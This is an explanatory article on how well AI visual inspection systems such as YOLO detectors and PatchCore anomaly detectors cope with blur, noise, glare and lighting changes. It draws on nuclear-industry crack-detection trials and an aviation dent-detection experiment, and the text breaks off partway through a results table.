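# Robustness of AI Visual Inspection to Poor Images, Hidden Surfaces and Unfamiliar Materials

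## How does an AI inspection system decide that a part is defective?

Automated visual inspection uses software to find defects in images of a part or structure. Manufacturers use it to check steel sheet, pills and circuit boards, and researchers have applied it to turbine blades, power-line insulators and railway fasteners already in service. People did this work before software did and still do a lot of it, but they get tired. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, cites research in which human inspectors missed up to 25% of certain defect types.

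In early automated systems, engineers chose the visual features by hand, often separately for each new kind of defect. Neural networks, which learn their features from example images, then replaced those systems, as *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) describes. This made inspection more flexible, but engineers no longer specify what a crack looks like. What the system treats as a crack or a sound surface depends on its training images, and its behavior on images unlike those is hard to predict.

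### From the camera to the verdict

When a camera photographs a metal bracket on a production line, the lighting, lens and camera angle determine what the image can show. Software then prepares the image, usually by shrinking it to the model's input size. Shrinking a photograph from 2,048 to 256 pixels across reduces a four-pixel-wide scratch to half a pixel. Some software also crops the image. A common research setting resizes it to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 × 224, which discards about 23% of the area. Baitieva and colleagues left out the crop in their tests because real defects can be near the edge.

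The model turns the prepared image into one or more scores. If a score is above a set threshold, the system reports a defect, and a person typically checks the reported parts. Inspection has to keep up with the production line. *Real-Time Industrial Defect Detection on Edge Hardware Using Fine-Tuned YOLOv8* (2026) puts the limit at under two seconds per station for a line that handles 60 jobs an hour. Current models are easily fast enough. The metal-sheet inspection system in *YOLO-Based Defect Detection for Metal Sheets* (Chou, Wang and Mao, 2025) takes 146 milliseconds per detection.

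Most of the variety lies in the model, and two designs dominate.

### Defect detectors: learning from labelled damage

A defect detector is a model trained on labelled examples to mark where defects appear in an image. Someone draws a box around every scratch and dent in the training photographs and names each one. Training then adjusts the model until its boxes resemble the drawn ones. The best-known family of detectors is YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues introduced in *You Only Look Once* (2015) to detect everyday objects such as people and cars.

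The original YOLO divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes, 98 in all, and the cell that contains an object's centre is used to detect that object. Each box has a confidence score, defined as the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the overlap between the box and the true one. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The network also estimates what kind of object it has found. A box with a 0.9 chance of containing an object, an overlap of 0.8 and a 0.75 chance that the object is a scratch would score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54 as a scratch. Software then drops boxes that score below the threshold and removes duplicates.

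The YOLO family has since reached YOLO27, one of the versions surveyed in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), and YOLO26 can already tilt its boxes to fit long, thin damage at any angle. These models still need many labelled examples of defects, which are hard to get because a well-run factory produces few defects and labelling them takes expertise. Chou and colleagues had so few metal-sheet images that they used a second neural network to generate more. A model may also miss kinds of damage that nobody labelled. Redmon and colleagues noted that their model struggled with objects in unfamiliar shapes or configurations. If an inspection system draws no box around an unfamiliar kind of damage, its output is the same as for a perfect part.

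### Anomaly detectors: learning what sound parts look like

An anomaly detector is a model trained mainly or only on defect-free images, and it flags whatever differs from them. It gives each image or pixel an anomaly score, which is higher the less the image or pixel resembles the defect-free examples. This suits factories because they have plenty of sound parts and don't have to list the possible defects beforehand. Some anomaly detectors try to redraw the image as a sound part and look for places where the copy differs. *IM-IAD* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of industrial methods, found that these perform worse than detectors that compare features.

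PatchCore, introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021), is the standard example of feature comparison. It uses a network already trained to classify everyday photographs and doesn't train it further. The network converts each small patch of the image into a feature, a list of numbers summarising how the patch looks. PatchCore takes its features from the middle layers because the final layers lose local detail and are biased towards the everyday categories the network was trained on. It also pools each feature with its neighbours, so that the result is less affected if the part is slightly out of position.

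The features from all the defect-free training images go into a memory bank. An image 224 pixels square yields 784 patches, and *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) gives a figure of about 200,000 features for a typical set of 200 to 300 images. PatchCore therefore keeps only some of them. It repeatedly picks the feature farthest from those already picked, which tends to preserve rare but normal details, such as the rim of a drilled hole, that a random sample could miss.

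To score a new image, PatchCore measures the distance from each patch to the nearest feature in the bank. It bases the score on the largest of these distances, because one bad patch is enough to make a part defective.

An invented example with two-number features shows the arithmetic. (Real features have hundreds of numbers or more, and the individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person.) Suppose the bank holds two patches of plain metal, at (2, 2) and (3, 2), and one patch of hole rim, at (8, 6). A new bracket gives three patches:

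| Patch of the new image | Feature | Distance to (2, 2) | Distance to (3, 2) | Distance to (8, 6) | Patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain metal | (2, 3) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 6.71 | 1.00 |
| Hole rim | (8, 5) | 6.71 | 5.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crack | (5, 6) | 5.00 | 4.47 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The image scores 3. With a threshold of 2 the system reports a defect, and the patch scores show where it is.

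Lamp drift or camera shake can cause errors even when the bank and threshold stay the same. If the lamp drifts and adds 3 to the first number of every patch, then on a bracket with no crack, the plain metal moves to (5, 3), which is 2.24 from its nearest neighbour in the bank, and the hole rim moves to (11, 5), which is 3.16 away. The system rejects a sound part. If the lamp stays steady but the camera shakes, so that blur softens the crack and shifts its feature to (7, 6), the crack is 1 away from the stored hole rim and the system misses it.

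The published PatchCore method also raises the score when the nearest stored feature is isolated in the bank. Other implementations omit this adjustment or average the distances to several neighbours, so two systems called PatchCore can give the same image different scores.

Labelled defects can also help train an anomaly detector, but studies disagree on how much. Xie and colleagues found that adding ten defective images improved results. Baitieva and colleagues trained detectors with 1,000 defective images of a real production part, and these did little or no better than the best detectors trained only on sound parts. They suspect this is because the detectors given defective images also train on artificial defects, which may not resemble real ones, and because their designs are over-tuned to one popular benchmark.

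### Where the threshold comes from

An anomaly score has no natural unit, so it is meaningful only in comparison with the scores that defect-free parts usually get. A sensible way to set the threshold is therefore to run the detector on defect-free images and choose a value that few of them exceed. *MIAD* (2022), a dataset for maintenance inspection, reports that industry usually wants no more than 1% of defect-free images to exceed the threshold, because people have to check every flagged image.

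The threshold must be set on defect-free images that the detector has not stored. PatchCore scores a patch by its distance from the nearest patch in its bank, so a stored patch scores zero. Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026) found in *The Threshold Paradox* that training images consistently score lower than new images of equally sound parts. A threshold set on the training images is therefore too low and sends many good parts to review.

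In many published studies, researchers instead tune the threshold on labelled defects from the test set, which makes the detector look more accurate than it is. When Cools and colleagues tuned a threshold on images of tiles but left out two related types of surface damage, the system missed 28 of 30 defects. A factory is in much the same position whenever a new kind of damage appears.

### Measuring the errors

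A miss occurs when the system passes a defective part, and a false call occurs when it reports a sound part as defective. The false-call rate is the share of sound images or areas that the system reports as defective. Raising the threshold reduces false calls but increases misses. The two errors are rarely equally serious, and Baitieva and colleagues consider a missed defect much worse than a false call. The common measures differ mainly in how they treat this trade-off.

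AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. If two defective images score 3 and 5 and three sound ones score 1, 2 and 4, the defective image scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC helps engineers choose between models, but it is a poor guide to how the chosen model will perform on the line. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.974 that found only 70.7% of small point defects at its working threshold. That figure ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% depending on which sound images Deng used for setup, while the AUROC barely changed.

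To estimate how much checking a factory can save, Baitieva and colleagues set the system to miss 2% of bad parts and measure the share of good parts it clears. On one real production dataset, PatchCore had an AUROC of 88% and cleared 16.5% of the good parts at that setting.

AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, measures how well a detector outlines defects, which matters when someone has to find, measure or repair the damage. At each threshold, it takes the fraction of each defect region that the detector has marked and averages over the regions, so a small pit counts as much as a long gouge. It then averages those results over the thresholds at which the detector wrongly marks no more than 30% of sound pixels. That limit is generous, since it allows almost 20,000 wrongly marked pixels in an image of 256 × 256 pixels. *AUPIMO* (Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues, 2024) shows a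 detector with an AU-PRO of 96.7% that gave a sound pill higher scores than a defective one. The paper proposes a stricter metric, which allows the detector to wrongly mark at most one sound pixel in 10,000.

Mean average precision is a similar measure for detectors that draw boxes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the calculation. Software ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and counts a box as correct if its overlap with a labelled box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. It then goes down the ranking and plots precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall (the share of labelled defects found so far). The area under that curve is the average precision for one class of defect, and mean average precision is the mean over all classes. It is useful for comparing defect detectors, but like AUROC it does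 not set an operating threshold.

Probability of detection, a measure from the older field of non-destructive testing, is the chance that an inspection with a fixed threshold finds a flaw of a given kind and size under given conditions. Engineers need it to decide how long an aircraft panel can safely fly between inspections, because that depends on how large a crack an inspection could miss. Demonstrating a probability of detection takes a good deal of statistics.

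### Why rare defects make most alarms false

If 10 out of 10,000 images (0.1%) show a defect, a system that detects 95% of defects with a false-call rate of 2% will find 9.5 of them on average. It will also flag 2% of the 9,990 images without defects, which is about 200. The reviewer therefore has to check about 209 images, of which roughly one in 22 shows a real defect.

Even at the 1% false-call rate that industry usually asks for, there are about ten false calls for every true find. If bad lighting raises the rate to 10%, the reviewer faces almost 1,000 false calls. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a quarter of the real finds also lowers the detection rate of the whole process from 95% to about 71%.

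Benchmark results don't show this, because many of the test images contain defects. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) counts 1,149 defective images among the 1,639 test images in AeBAD-S, a public collection of aero-engine blade photographs. On those test images, the same imaginary system would be right in 99% of its reports.

### When the images change

All these figures apply only to the images they were measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it receives in use, caused for example by a new lamp, a dirtier lens or a different supplier's alloy. Anomaly detectors are vulnerable to it by design because they flag departures from the training images, including those caused by a new lamp. Shift can also make thresholds unreliable. Deng's method for setting a threshold comes with a mathematical guarantee on the false-call rate, but the guarantee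 no longer holds if sound parts begin to score differently. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025) lists threshold-setting and robustness to shift among the problems that researchers have yet to solve well enough for practical use. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) included lighting changes in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* to test robustness to shift.

One response is to specify in advance the system's operational design domain, a term familiar from self-driving cars that means the range of conditions under which a system is meant to work. For a camera inspecting aircraft skin, this might specify the distance, viewing angle, light level, permitted paints and tolerable amount of dirt. Testers can then check the system within that range, and operators have a reason to stop using it when conditions fall outside. Specifying the range does not make the system reliable within it.

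"Poor conditions" covers three problems that need different remedies. In the bracket example, blur, noise or darkness can remove evidence from the image, so the crack is still in the frame but its feature is closer to those of sound metal. A sharper photograph might restore the evidence. Dirt, shadow or another component can hide the crack from the camera, leaving no crack patch to score. The remedy is to clean the surface or move the camera. If the material is unfamiliar, every sound patch lies far from the bank, even in a perfect photograph of a fully visible surface, because the bank contains nothing like it. A better camera does not help in this case, and the system needs to learn what the new material looks like without defects.

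## What must an image contain for a defect to be detectable?

Human inspectors and software can use only the recorded pixels. A crack is detectable only if it changes some of those pixels by more than the random noise does, and in a way that scratches and machining marks don't.

Much of the evidence on when defects are visible in an image comes from nuclear power. Because of the radiation, inspectors look for cracks inside reactors through a camera lowered into the water. American utilities wanted to replace some ultrasonic examinations with this method because it is quicker and exposes people to less radiation. The regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), therefore paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to find out how reliable it is. The NRC's *An Assessment of Visual Testing* (2004) reviewed earlier research and photographed cracked steel samples. *A Study of Remote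 Visual Methods to Detect Cracking in Reactor Components* (2007) tested six variables: crack size, lighting, scanning speed, camera resolution, surface shine and surface condition. *Reliability Assessment of Remote Visual Examination* (2018) tested working inspection teams. All the inspectors were people, but the optics are the same for software.

### Pixels, motion and noise

Suppose a camera has 4,000 pixels across a view 400 mm wide. Each pixel covers 0.1 mm, so a crack 0.1 mm wide fills one pixel if it lines up with the grid. If it straddles two pixels evenly, it half fills each and looks half as dark.

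A crack narrower than a pixel still darkens it, because a pixel records the average brightness of the area it covers. Suppose the metal is 100 grey levels brighter than the crack, on the usual scale of 256. A crack 0.02 mm wide takes up a fifth of the pixel and darkens it by 20 levels. The 2007 NRC study illustrates visibility with lines on a grey box. Lines more than 20 levels darker than the box are clear to a viewer, lines 10 to 20 levels darker are faint, and lines less than 10 levels darker are very hard to see.

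If the camera moves across the crack at 10 mm/s with an exposure of 1/50 s, it travels 0.2 mm while the shutter is open, which smears the crack over two pixels. The crack covers any one pixel for at most half the exposure, so the darkening halves. Movement along the crack has almost no effect. The table shows the effects of closer framing and a shorter exposure, assuming a perfect lens.

| View and exposure, camera at 10 mm/s | Pixel size | Smear | Darkening from 0.1 mm crack | Darkening from 0.02 mm crack | Cost |
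|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm, 1/50 s | 0.1 mm | 2 pixels | 50 levels | 10 levels | Starting point |
| 100 mm, 1/50 s | 0.025 mm | 8 pixels | 50 levels | 10 levels | 16 times as many images |
| 400 mm, 1/500 s | 0.1 mm | 0.2 pixels | 95 levels | 20 levels | A tenth of the light |
| 100 mm, 1/500 s | 0.025 mm | 0.8 pixels | 100 levels | 69 levels | Both |

Because the camera still travels 0.2 mm during the exposure, closer framing alone spreads the same faint smear over more pixels without making the crack any darker. Closer framing becomes worthwhile once the exposure is short.

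A short exposure, however, makes the image noisier. Light arrives as photons, and the number reaching a pixel varies randomly by about its square root. Suppose a pixel on bare metal collects 10,000 photons in 1/50 s and records a brightness of 150. The random variation is about 100 photons, or 1%, which is 1.5 grey levels. At 1/500 s the pixel collects 1,000 photons and the variation is about 3%, or nearly 5 grey levels after the camera amplifies the image to its original brightness. The shorter exposure doubles the contrast between the 0.02 mm crack and the metal but triples the noise, so the crack is harder to detect.

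A lamp ten times as bright would solve this. So would keeping the 1/50 s exposure and moving at a tenth of the speed, if the inspection can take ten times as long. Opening the lens aperture also lets in more light, but it narrows the range of distances that are in focus, so a curved part may be sharp in the middle and blurred at the edges. Poor focus makes a crack fainter, much as motion does, but spreads the darkness in every direction.

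The 2007 NRC study measured how motion affected the images from one reactor camera. The contrast of a crack 0.125 mm wide dropped slightly at 6 mm/s, and at 76 mm/s it was less than half the stationary value. Other cameras will have different limits. Inspectors said that slow movement also helped, because it let them see the surface from several angles.

Closer framing makes inspection slower. The 2004 NRC review estimates that inspecting a pipe weld 61 cm in diameter at 0.01 mm per pixel would take about five hours, because a 640 × 480 camera would see only 6.4 × 4.8 mm at a time and would pause for five seconds at each position. At high magnification, inspectors can also lose track of where they are on the part, and fewer of a crack's bends and branches fit on the screen.

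Video compression can remove evidence of a defect after the camera has captured it, because it saves space by discarding fine, faint detail such as a narrow crack. In the first phase of the 2018 NRC trials, recorded video looked less clear than live video, especially on ceramic samples with little surface texture. A later check with a test chart on clear glass found no significant loss. The researchers suspect that the loss depends on the surface and the compression settings, so the result on glass may not apply to ceramic.

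### Lighting and glare

A crack usually looks dark because little of the light that enters it comes back out. With the lamp at a low angle, flat metal reflects the light away from the camera, and the edges of the crack can look bright instead. If a narrow crack produces dark and bright areas within one pixel, they can cancel out.

In the 2007 NRC study, lighting affected the visibility of a crack 0.012 mm wide more than image resolution did. Under diffuse light shining along the camera's line of sight, the crack was 10 to 60 levels darker than the metal. Reducing the image to ordinary video resolution cut this difference to between 0 and 20 levels. Under a bare spotlight, the difference was essentially zero even at full resolution, although nearby scratches stood out strongly.

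One inspector rated the visibility of known cracks in 192 combinations of sample, surface finish and lighting. The ratings were "excellent" or "good" in 70% of cases with the diffuse on-axis light, 44% with spotlights and 40% with a diffuse ring light. Spotlights did much better when they shone parallel to the crack (53%) than across it (25%), and in one photograph two badly placed spotlights hid a crack 0.125 mm wide. Nobody knows beforehand which way a crack will run, so a fixed spotlight will hide some of them. The ratings are one person's opinions of cracks that were known to be there, so they are useful for comparing lamps but are not detection rates.

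Shiny metal is harder to light because it reflects the lamp like a mirror. Where the glare is strong enough, both crack and metal reach maximum brightness and the image shows no difference between them. Dull oxide reduces glare, and stains sometimes draw attention to a crack. Oxide might also cover cracks, but the study did not test this. On a patchy surface, an exposure that suits the pale areas leaves the dark ones too dark to judge.

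Scratches make cracks harder to detect because the two look alike. The inspector rated visibility as "poor" in 17% of cases when scratches ran across the crack and in 46% when they ran parallel to it.

### How many cracks did trained inspectors find?

The 2007 NRC study also included a small search test. Four inspectors used a fixed-focus reactor camera to examine 30 underwater areas of steel, 17 of which contained cracks. They could report a definite crack or an "area of interest". Crack widths are in micrometres (µm), or thousandths of a millimetre.

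| Crack width | Reported as a definite crack | Reported as a crack or area of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 µm | 0% | 6% |
| 20–40 µm | 11% | 37% |
| 40–100 µm | 32% | 42% |
| Over 100 µm | 92% | 92% |

Three of the inspectors also tried a camera that could pan and zoom. It helped only the one who spent four and a half hours on the test, who found every crack wider than 20 µm. The other two took about two hours each and found only the largest cracks.

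The 2018 NRC trials were larger and closer to real practice. In the second of three phases, five teams from inspection companies examined 44 steel and ceramic samples without knowing which were cracked. On steel, four teams found 62% to 78% of the cracks, and the fifth found only 15%, which the researchers could not explain. In the third phase, teams had more practice samples, extra lamps and a second analyst to review the findings. They found 77% of the cracks, with about one false call for every two metres of sound material. Some of the improvement may have come from an easier test, because the organisers had stopped counting very small cracks and many of those along weld edges, which they considered unrealistic.

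In that third phase, detection reached 80% at a crack width of about 25 µm and 90% at about 30 µm. Width predicted detection better than length did. This makes sense because doubling the width of a very narrow crack doubles its contrast, while doubling its length only adds more equally faint pixels. In the second phase, every team missed two very large cracks that ran along the edge of a weld.

A crack's length and depth matter more for safety than its width. The 2004 NRC review found that engineers can tell almost nothing about a crack's depth from its width. It describes two cracks that both went halfway through the metal, one 12 µm wide and the other 125 µm.

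Stress holds open fatigue cracks, which form under repeated loading. The review gives the maximum width as 4aσ/E, where a is the crack's depth, σ is the stress pulling it open and E is the material's stiffness. For a crack 5 mm deep in steel with a stiffness of 200,000 MPa, a stress of 100 MPa gives 4 × 5 × 100 / 200,000 = 0.01 mm, or 10 µm. With no stress, the width is zero. Inspectors examine reactors during shutdowns, when pressure and temperature differences have gone and cracks are probably at their narrowest. Typical cracks in stainless steel reactor parts have median widths of 16 to 30 µm, according to the 2007 NRC study, so many are near or below the width that the teams could find reliably.

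The trials also left out curved parts, oxide deposits, murky water and radiation damage to cameras. The 77% figure is therefore better read as a result for good conditions than as a forecast for a working reactor.

### Do these results apply to software?

The organisers of the 2018 NRC trials decided that automated image analysis was too immature to include. None of these percentages is a detection rate for software, and only tests of the models themselves can show how much accuracy they lose to blur and noise.

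The physical limits also apply to software, which cannot distinguish a crack from the surrounding metal if glare has made both white. Software may have less detail to work with than a person at a monitor, because many systems shrink the image before analyzing it.

Software does not share the limits of human eyesight. People can distinguish roughly 100 to 200 shades of grey, while software can use all 256. A crack five levels darker than the metal is nearly invisible to a person looking at a screen, but software could find it if the noise is low, especially by combining evidence along the crack's length. The 25 µm figure is therefore not an inherent limit for software, and it might not hold for people using a different camera either.

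The most worrying result for software is that teams in the 2018 trials missed many cracks that researchers could see when they reviewed the video. In several cases, the team had looked at the mark from different angles and changed the lighting, then misjudged it as something other than a crack. Higher resolution might have helped with some of these, even though the marks were already visible. Software doesn't get tired or rush, but it still has to tell a crack from a scratch, and a system that works on stored images can't change the lighting and look again.

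### Why can a camera pass a wire test and still miss a crack?

Under nuclear industry guidelines, operators check the camera before an inspection by confirming that they can see two crossed wires, each 12 µm thick. The fixed-focus camera in the 2007 NRC study passed this check before each test, but the inspectors still missed nearly every crack under 20 µm.

A wire doesn't have to look sharp to be visible. The 2004 NRC review shows a 12 µm wire photographed with pixels about ten times as wide. The wire appears as a faint, fuzzy line, which is enough to pass. The review quotes a visual testing handbook as saying that even legally blind people can reliably detect a black line 0.75 mm wide.

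A wire is also round and sits on top of the surface, so it reflects light in all directions and can cast a shadow wider than itself. A crack is a slot, so it can do neither. In one of the review's photographs, lit from the side, a 25 µm wire is easier to see than a crack five times as wide.

The check is also easier than the inspection. The wires are straight, the background is often a plain grey card, and the operator knows where to look. The camera is usually still during the check but may be moving during the inspection.

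A resolution chart is a better test of sharpness. It has sets of parallel lines that get finer and closer together, and the operator finds where they merge. One camera in the 2004 review could separate 11.31 pairs of black and white lines per millimetre, so it could resolve a gap of 44 µm. But a chart is still flat, clean and high in contrast, so it can't show whether the lamp is at the right angle for a crack in shiny steel, or whether a viewer would mistake that crack for a scratch.

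The review recommends testing the camera on a real crack of suitable width in a surface like the one to be inspected. The equivalent for an automated system would be to run the cracked sample through the whole process at working speed and see whether the software reports the crack. This would catch a failed lamp or a wrong compression setting, but one sample can't establish a detection rate or replace automatic checks on the quality of each image.

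### Can sharpening or AI upscaling recover the detail?

Sharpening increases the differences between neighbouring pixels. This can help a person see a faint crack, but only if the camera recorded some difference between the crack and the surface around it. Sharpening also strengthens noise and scratches.

Defects are often hard to detect because two different surfaces can produce the same image. With pixels 0.1 mm wide, a straight crack 0.01 mm wide and 100 levels darker than the metal lowers the pixel's brightness by 10 levels. A shallow scratch 0.05 mm wide and 20 levels darker also lowers it by 10. If the pixels are identical, no calculation on them can distinguish the crack from the scratch.

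AI upscaling can't recover detail that the camera didn't capture. An upscaling model enlarges an image by adding detail of the kind that was common in its training images. If most of the fine lines in those images were scratches, it will tend to draw a scratch. The result may look sharp and convincing, but a reviewer can't tell which details the model added.

Software can partly reverse motion blur if the camera's motion is known, but some detail can't be recovered. In the example with a two-pixel smear, a pattern of fine light and dark lines that repeats every two pixels is lost. During the exposure each pixel collects light from one complete cycle, so they all record the same grey.

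Taking more photographs adds new measurements. Several images offset by a fraction of a pixel can reveal finer detail than any one of them, and moving the lamp can reveal a crack that glare had hidden. If an unclear mark could be a serious crack, it is safer to photograph it again from closer up, with the camera still.

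## How much accuracy do blur, noise and brightness changes cost?

Blur and noise can erase a crack from an image, but a model can also fail when a person still sees the crack clearly. Nobody can predict from the optics how much degradation will make a model fail, so researchers degrade images on purpose and count the errors.

### How a simulated-corruption test works

The tester starts with a trained model and labelled test images it has never seen. The tester freezes the model, keeping its internal numbers and threshold as they would be in use. After recording the model's performance on the clean images, the tester uses software to add a simulated corruption, such as a slight blur, to every image and runs the model again. The labels remain correct because blurring a picture of a dent doesn't remove the dent from the part. Repeating the run at higher severities gives a curve of performance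 against severity for each kind of corruption.

The curve is most useful when an engineer can measure the severity on site. Suppose an inspection drone's operational design domain allows a speed of 1 m/s and an exposure of 1/250 s, and each pixel covers 1 mm of the fuselage. The camera moves 4 mm during the exposure, so the worst permitted smear is 4 pixels. If the model still meets its detection target at 4 pixels, it is robust enough to motion blur for this use. Its failure at 20 pixels then matters only if images that blurred could be inspected without anyone noticing the problem. If the model meets the target only up to 2 pixels, the operator has to halve the speed limit, shorten the exposure or get a better model.

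Many studies instead use numbered severity levels, usually one to five, which are harder to interpret. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), a study of image classifiers outside inspection, set its levels by measuring how much each corruption changed 500 images per dataset. Level 1 corresponds to a typical error of about 14 grey levels per pixel, and level 5 to between 51 and 64. Even then, some corruptions were often harsher than others at level 5. Readers can therefore compare levels within one kind of corruption, but level 3 blur and level 3 noise may not be equally difficult.

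The harshness of a test also depends on whether the software corrupts the image before or after shrinking it for the model. Camera noise arises before shrinking. Shrinking a photograph from 2,048 to 256 pixels across by averaging merges each block of 64 pixels into one, which cuts random noise to an eighth. If the same noise is added after shrinking, the noise in the image the model receives is eight times as strong.

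### Turning the curve into a number

The simplest summary is the relative performance loss:

relative loss = (clean score − corrupted score) / clean score

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a study of street scenes, reports the share of the clean score that is kept rather than the share lost. Its robustness score is the average score on corrupted images divided by the score on clean images, so 0.8 means an average relative loss of 20%.

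In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) tested their classifier, which sorts photographs of steel into six types of surface defect, on 270 degraded images. Each image had a 70% chance of receiving each of blur, a brightness change and noise. At the mildest setting, accuracy fell from 99.26% to 87.78%, a relative loss of (99.26 − 87.78) / 99.26 = 11.6%.

That figure slightly understates the damage, because a classifier that guesses among six equally common defects is right 16.7% of the time. Only 82.59 points of the clean score are above chance, and the 11.48-point drop is 13.9% of that.

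| Blur radius (pixels) | Brightness change | Noise (grey levels) | Accuracy | Relative loss | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 99.26% | – | – |
| 0.6 | Up to 12% | 15 | 87.78% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| 1.2 | Up to 24% | 31 | 38.52% | 61.2% | 73.5% |
| 1.8 | Up to 36% | 46 | 33.70% | 66.0% | 79.4% |

Averaging the three corrupted results gives a robustness score of 0.54, but this hides the fact that most of the accuracy loss occurs between the first and second settings. An operator needs to know which side of that drop the working conditions are on.

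The test combined the three corruptions, so it can't show which of them reduced accuracy. It also can't measure a miss rate or a false-call rate, because every image in the dataset shows a defect and all the errors are confusions between one defect and another.

### The aircraft dent experiment

EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* describes a test of a YOLO model on corrupted images of aircraft damage. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the MLEAP project for EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. The project's executive summary, EASA's *MLEAP Final report*, is dated May 2024 and states that the opinions are the contractors' own. The results are therefore from 2024, and the model is several generations behind current YOLO versions.

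The contractors fine-tuned a YOLOv5 model, already trained to detect everyday objects, on 3,695 Airbus images. It was trained to detect three classes, two of which were types of dent, labelled dent_al and dent_lb.

The scores on clean images were low and inconsistent. The original model had an average precision of 52.1% on dent_al and 66.9% on dent_lb. The contractors also built a version with a simpler calculation inside each artificial neuron, so that mathematical analysis would take less computation. It scored 80.1% on dent_al but only 14.6% on dent_lb. The contractors note that some of these results came from a smaller test set, and they give 54.2% and 69.3% for the full data without making clear which version produced them. The project's target was 95% accuracy in detecting damage. Average precision is a different measure, but the model was clearly some way from being usable even on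 clean images.

For the corruption tests, the contractors went back to the original model and used 522 test images. They increased each corruption in steps from 0 to 9 and published the results mostly as curves.

| Corruption | Size of each step | dent_al | dent_lb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur (equal in all directions) | Progressively stronger | Failed at most steps | Fell sharply, then levelled off near 30% |
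| Horizontal or vertical blur | 10 more pixels of smear | Failed | Lasted slightly longer, then failed |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 more in standard deviation | Failed | Lasted slightly longer, then failed |
| Brightening | 0.25 more in the brightness setting | Failed | Failed |

If we take 66.9% as the clean score, dent_lb loses 55% of that score under Gaussian blur before levelling off at 30%. That was the best result in the experiment.

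Some of these corruptions are far harsher than a working camera should produce. A typical dent in the images is 40 to 50 pixels wide, so the ninth step of directional blur smears each point over about twice the dent's width. Even the first step, at 10 pixels, exceeds the 4-pixel limit in the drone example. If the noise setting uses the common brightness scale of 0 to 1, its first step is about 26 grey levels, compared with about 5 from the short exposure in the earlier crack example.

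The experiment therefore shows that this model fails under heavy corruption, but it is less informative about ordinary hangar conditions. Smaller steps tied to real camera settings would have been more useful. The low end of the scale is still worrying, because a dent 45 pixels wide should remain visible after a 10-pixel smear. If the model misses the dent at that level, it is probably failing to use evidence that is still in the image.

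EASA's contractors suggest that dent_al did worse because the training images were unbalanced or because that kind of dent is harder to learn. They propose adding altered images to the training set.

### Can mathematics prove that a detection is stable?

A corruption test only samples the possible images, so a model that passes on 522 of them could fail on another. Formal verification tries to rule out such failures with a proof. The verifier takes one image and a limit on how much each pixel may change, then calculates a range that contains every output the model could produce within that limit. If the whole range is above the detection threshold, no change within the limit can make the detection disappear.

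EASA's contractors tried this with the simplified version of the dent detector on 48 randomly chosen images, allowing pixels to change in and just around each detection. If each pixel can go up or down by one grey level or stay the same, a patch of 50 × 50 pixels has 3²⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. The verifier covered all the versions together. Each analysis took about half an hour, and every detection stayed stable.

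The proof guarantees that an answer won't change, whether or not it is right, and it covered the model's wrong answers too. The model correctly classified only 61 of the 105 boxes in the 48 images, including just 6 of the 14 dent_lb boxes. The proof doesn't cover dents that the model missed completely, and it applies only to the images that the verifier analysed.

A change of one grey level is also tiny. Even the less noisy exposure in the crack example had random noise of about 1.5 grey levels, so the proof would not cover an ordinary second photograph of the same dent.

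For larger changes the contractors got no meaningful results, because the calculated ranges became too wide. A verifier can't calculate exactly how millions of numbers vary together, so it over-approximates, using ranges that are certain to contain the true values but are usually wider than necessary.

Suppose a pixel changes by *d* grey levels. One neuron's output changes by 3*d*, another's by 2*d*, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first, so the true result is a change of *d*. A simple verifier tracks the two neurons separately, so its calculated range includes the case where the first is at its highest while the second is at its lowest. That can never happen, but including it makes the range five times too wide. If the detection survives any drop of less than 10 in this result, it is safe for pixel changes below 10, but the verifier can prove this only for changes below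 2.

In a large network this excess can build up over many layers, so a failed proof leaves open whether the detection is stable. Low confidence may be a warning sign. In the successful analyses, the output range was about 100 times as wide when the model's confidence that a box contained an object was below 50% as when it was above 90%. The contractors say this needs further study.

### Why do anomaly detectors lose so much?

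To measure how badly changes in the camera or lighting upset anomaly detectors, Baitieva and colleagues tested eight of them on 12 kinds of product. They simulated drift, meaning gradual changes in imaging conditions, by altering every test image in one or two ways. The alterations came from three groups:

- blur or noise
- changes in brightness, contrast and colour of up to 50%, or artificial shadows
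- small rotations, crops and changes of perspective

The table gives each detector's AUROC and the share of good parts it could clear while missing 2% of bad ones. Random guessing would score 50% on the first measure and 2% on the second. The second measure comes from the supplement by Baitieva and colleagues.

| Detector | How it works | AUROC, clean | AUROC, altered | Loss above chance | Good parts cleared, clean | Good parts cleared, altered |
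|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Compares patches with stored ones | 91.6% | 74.4% | 41% | 40.9% | 14.2% |
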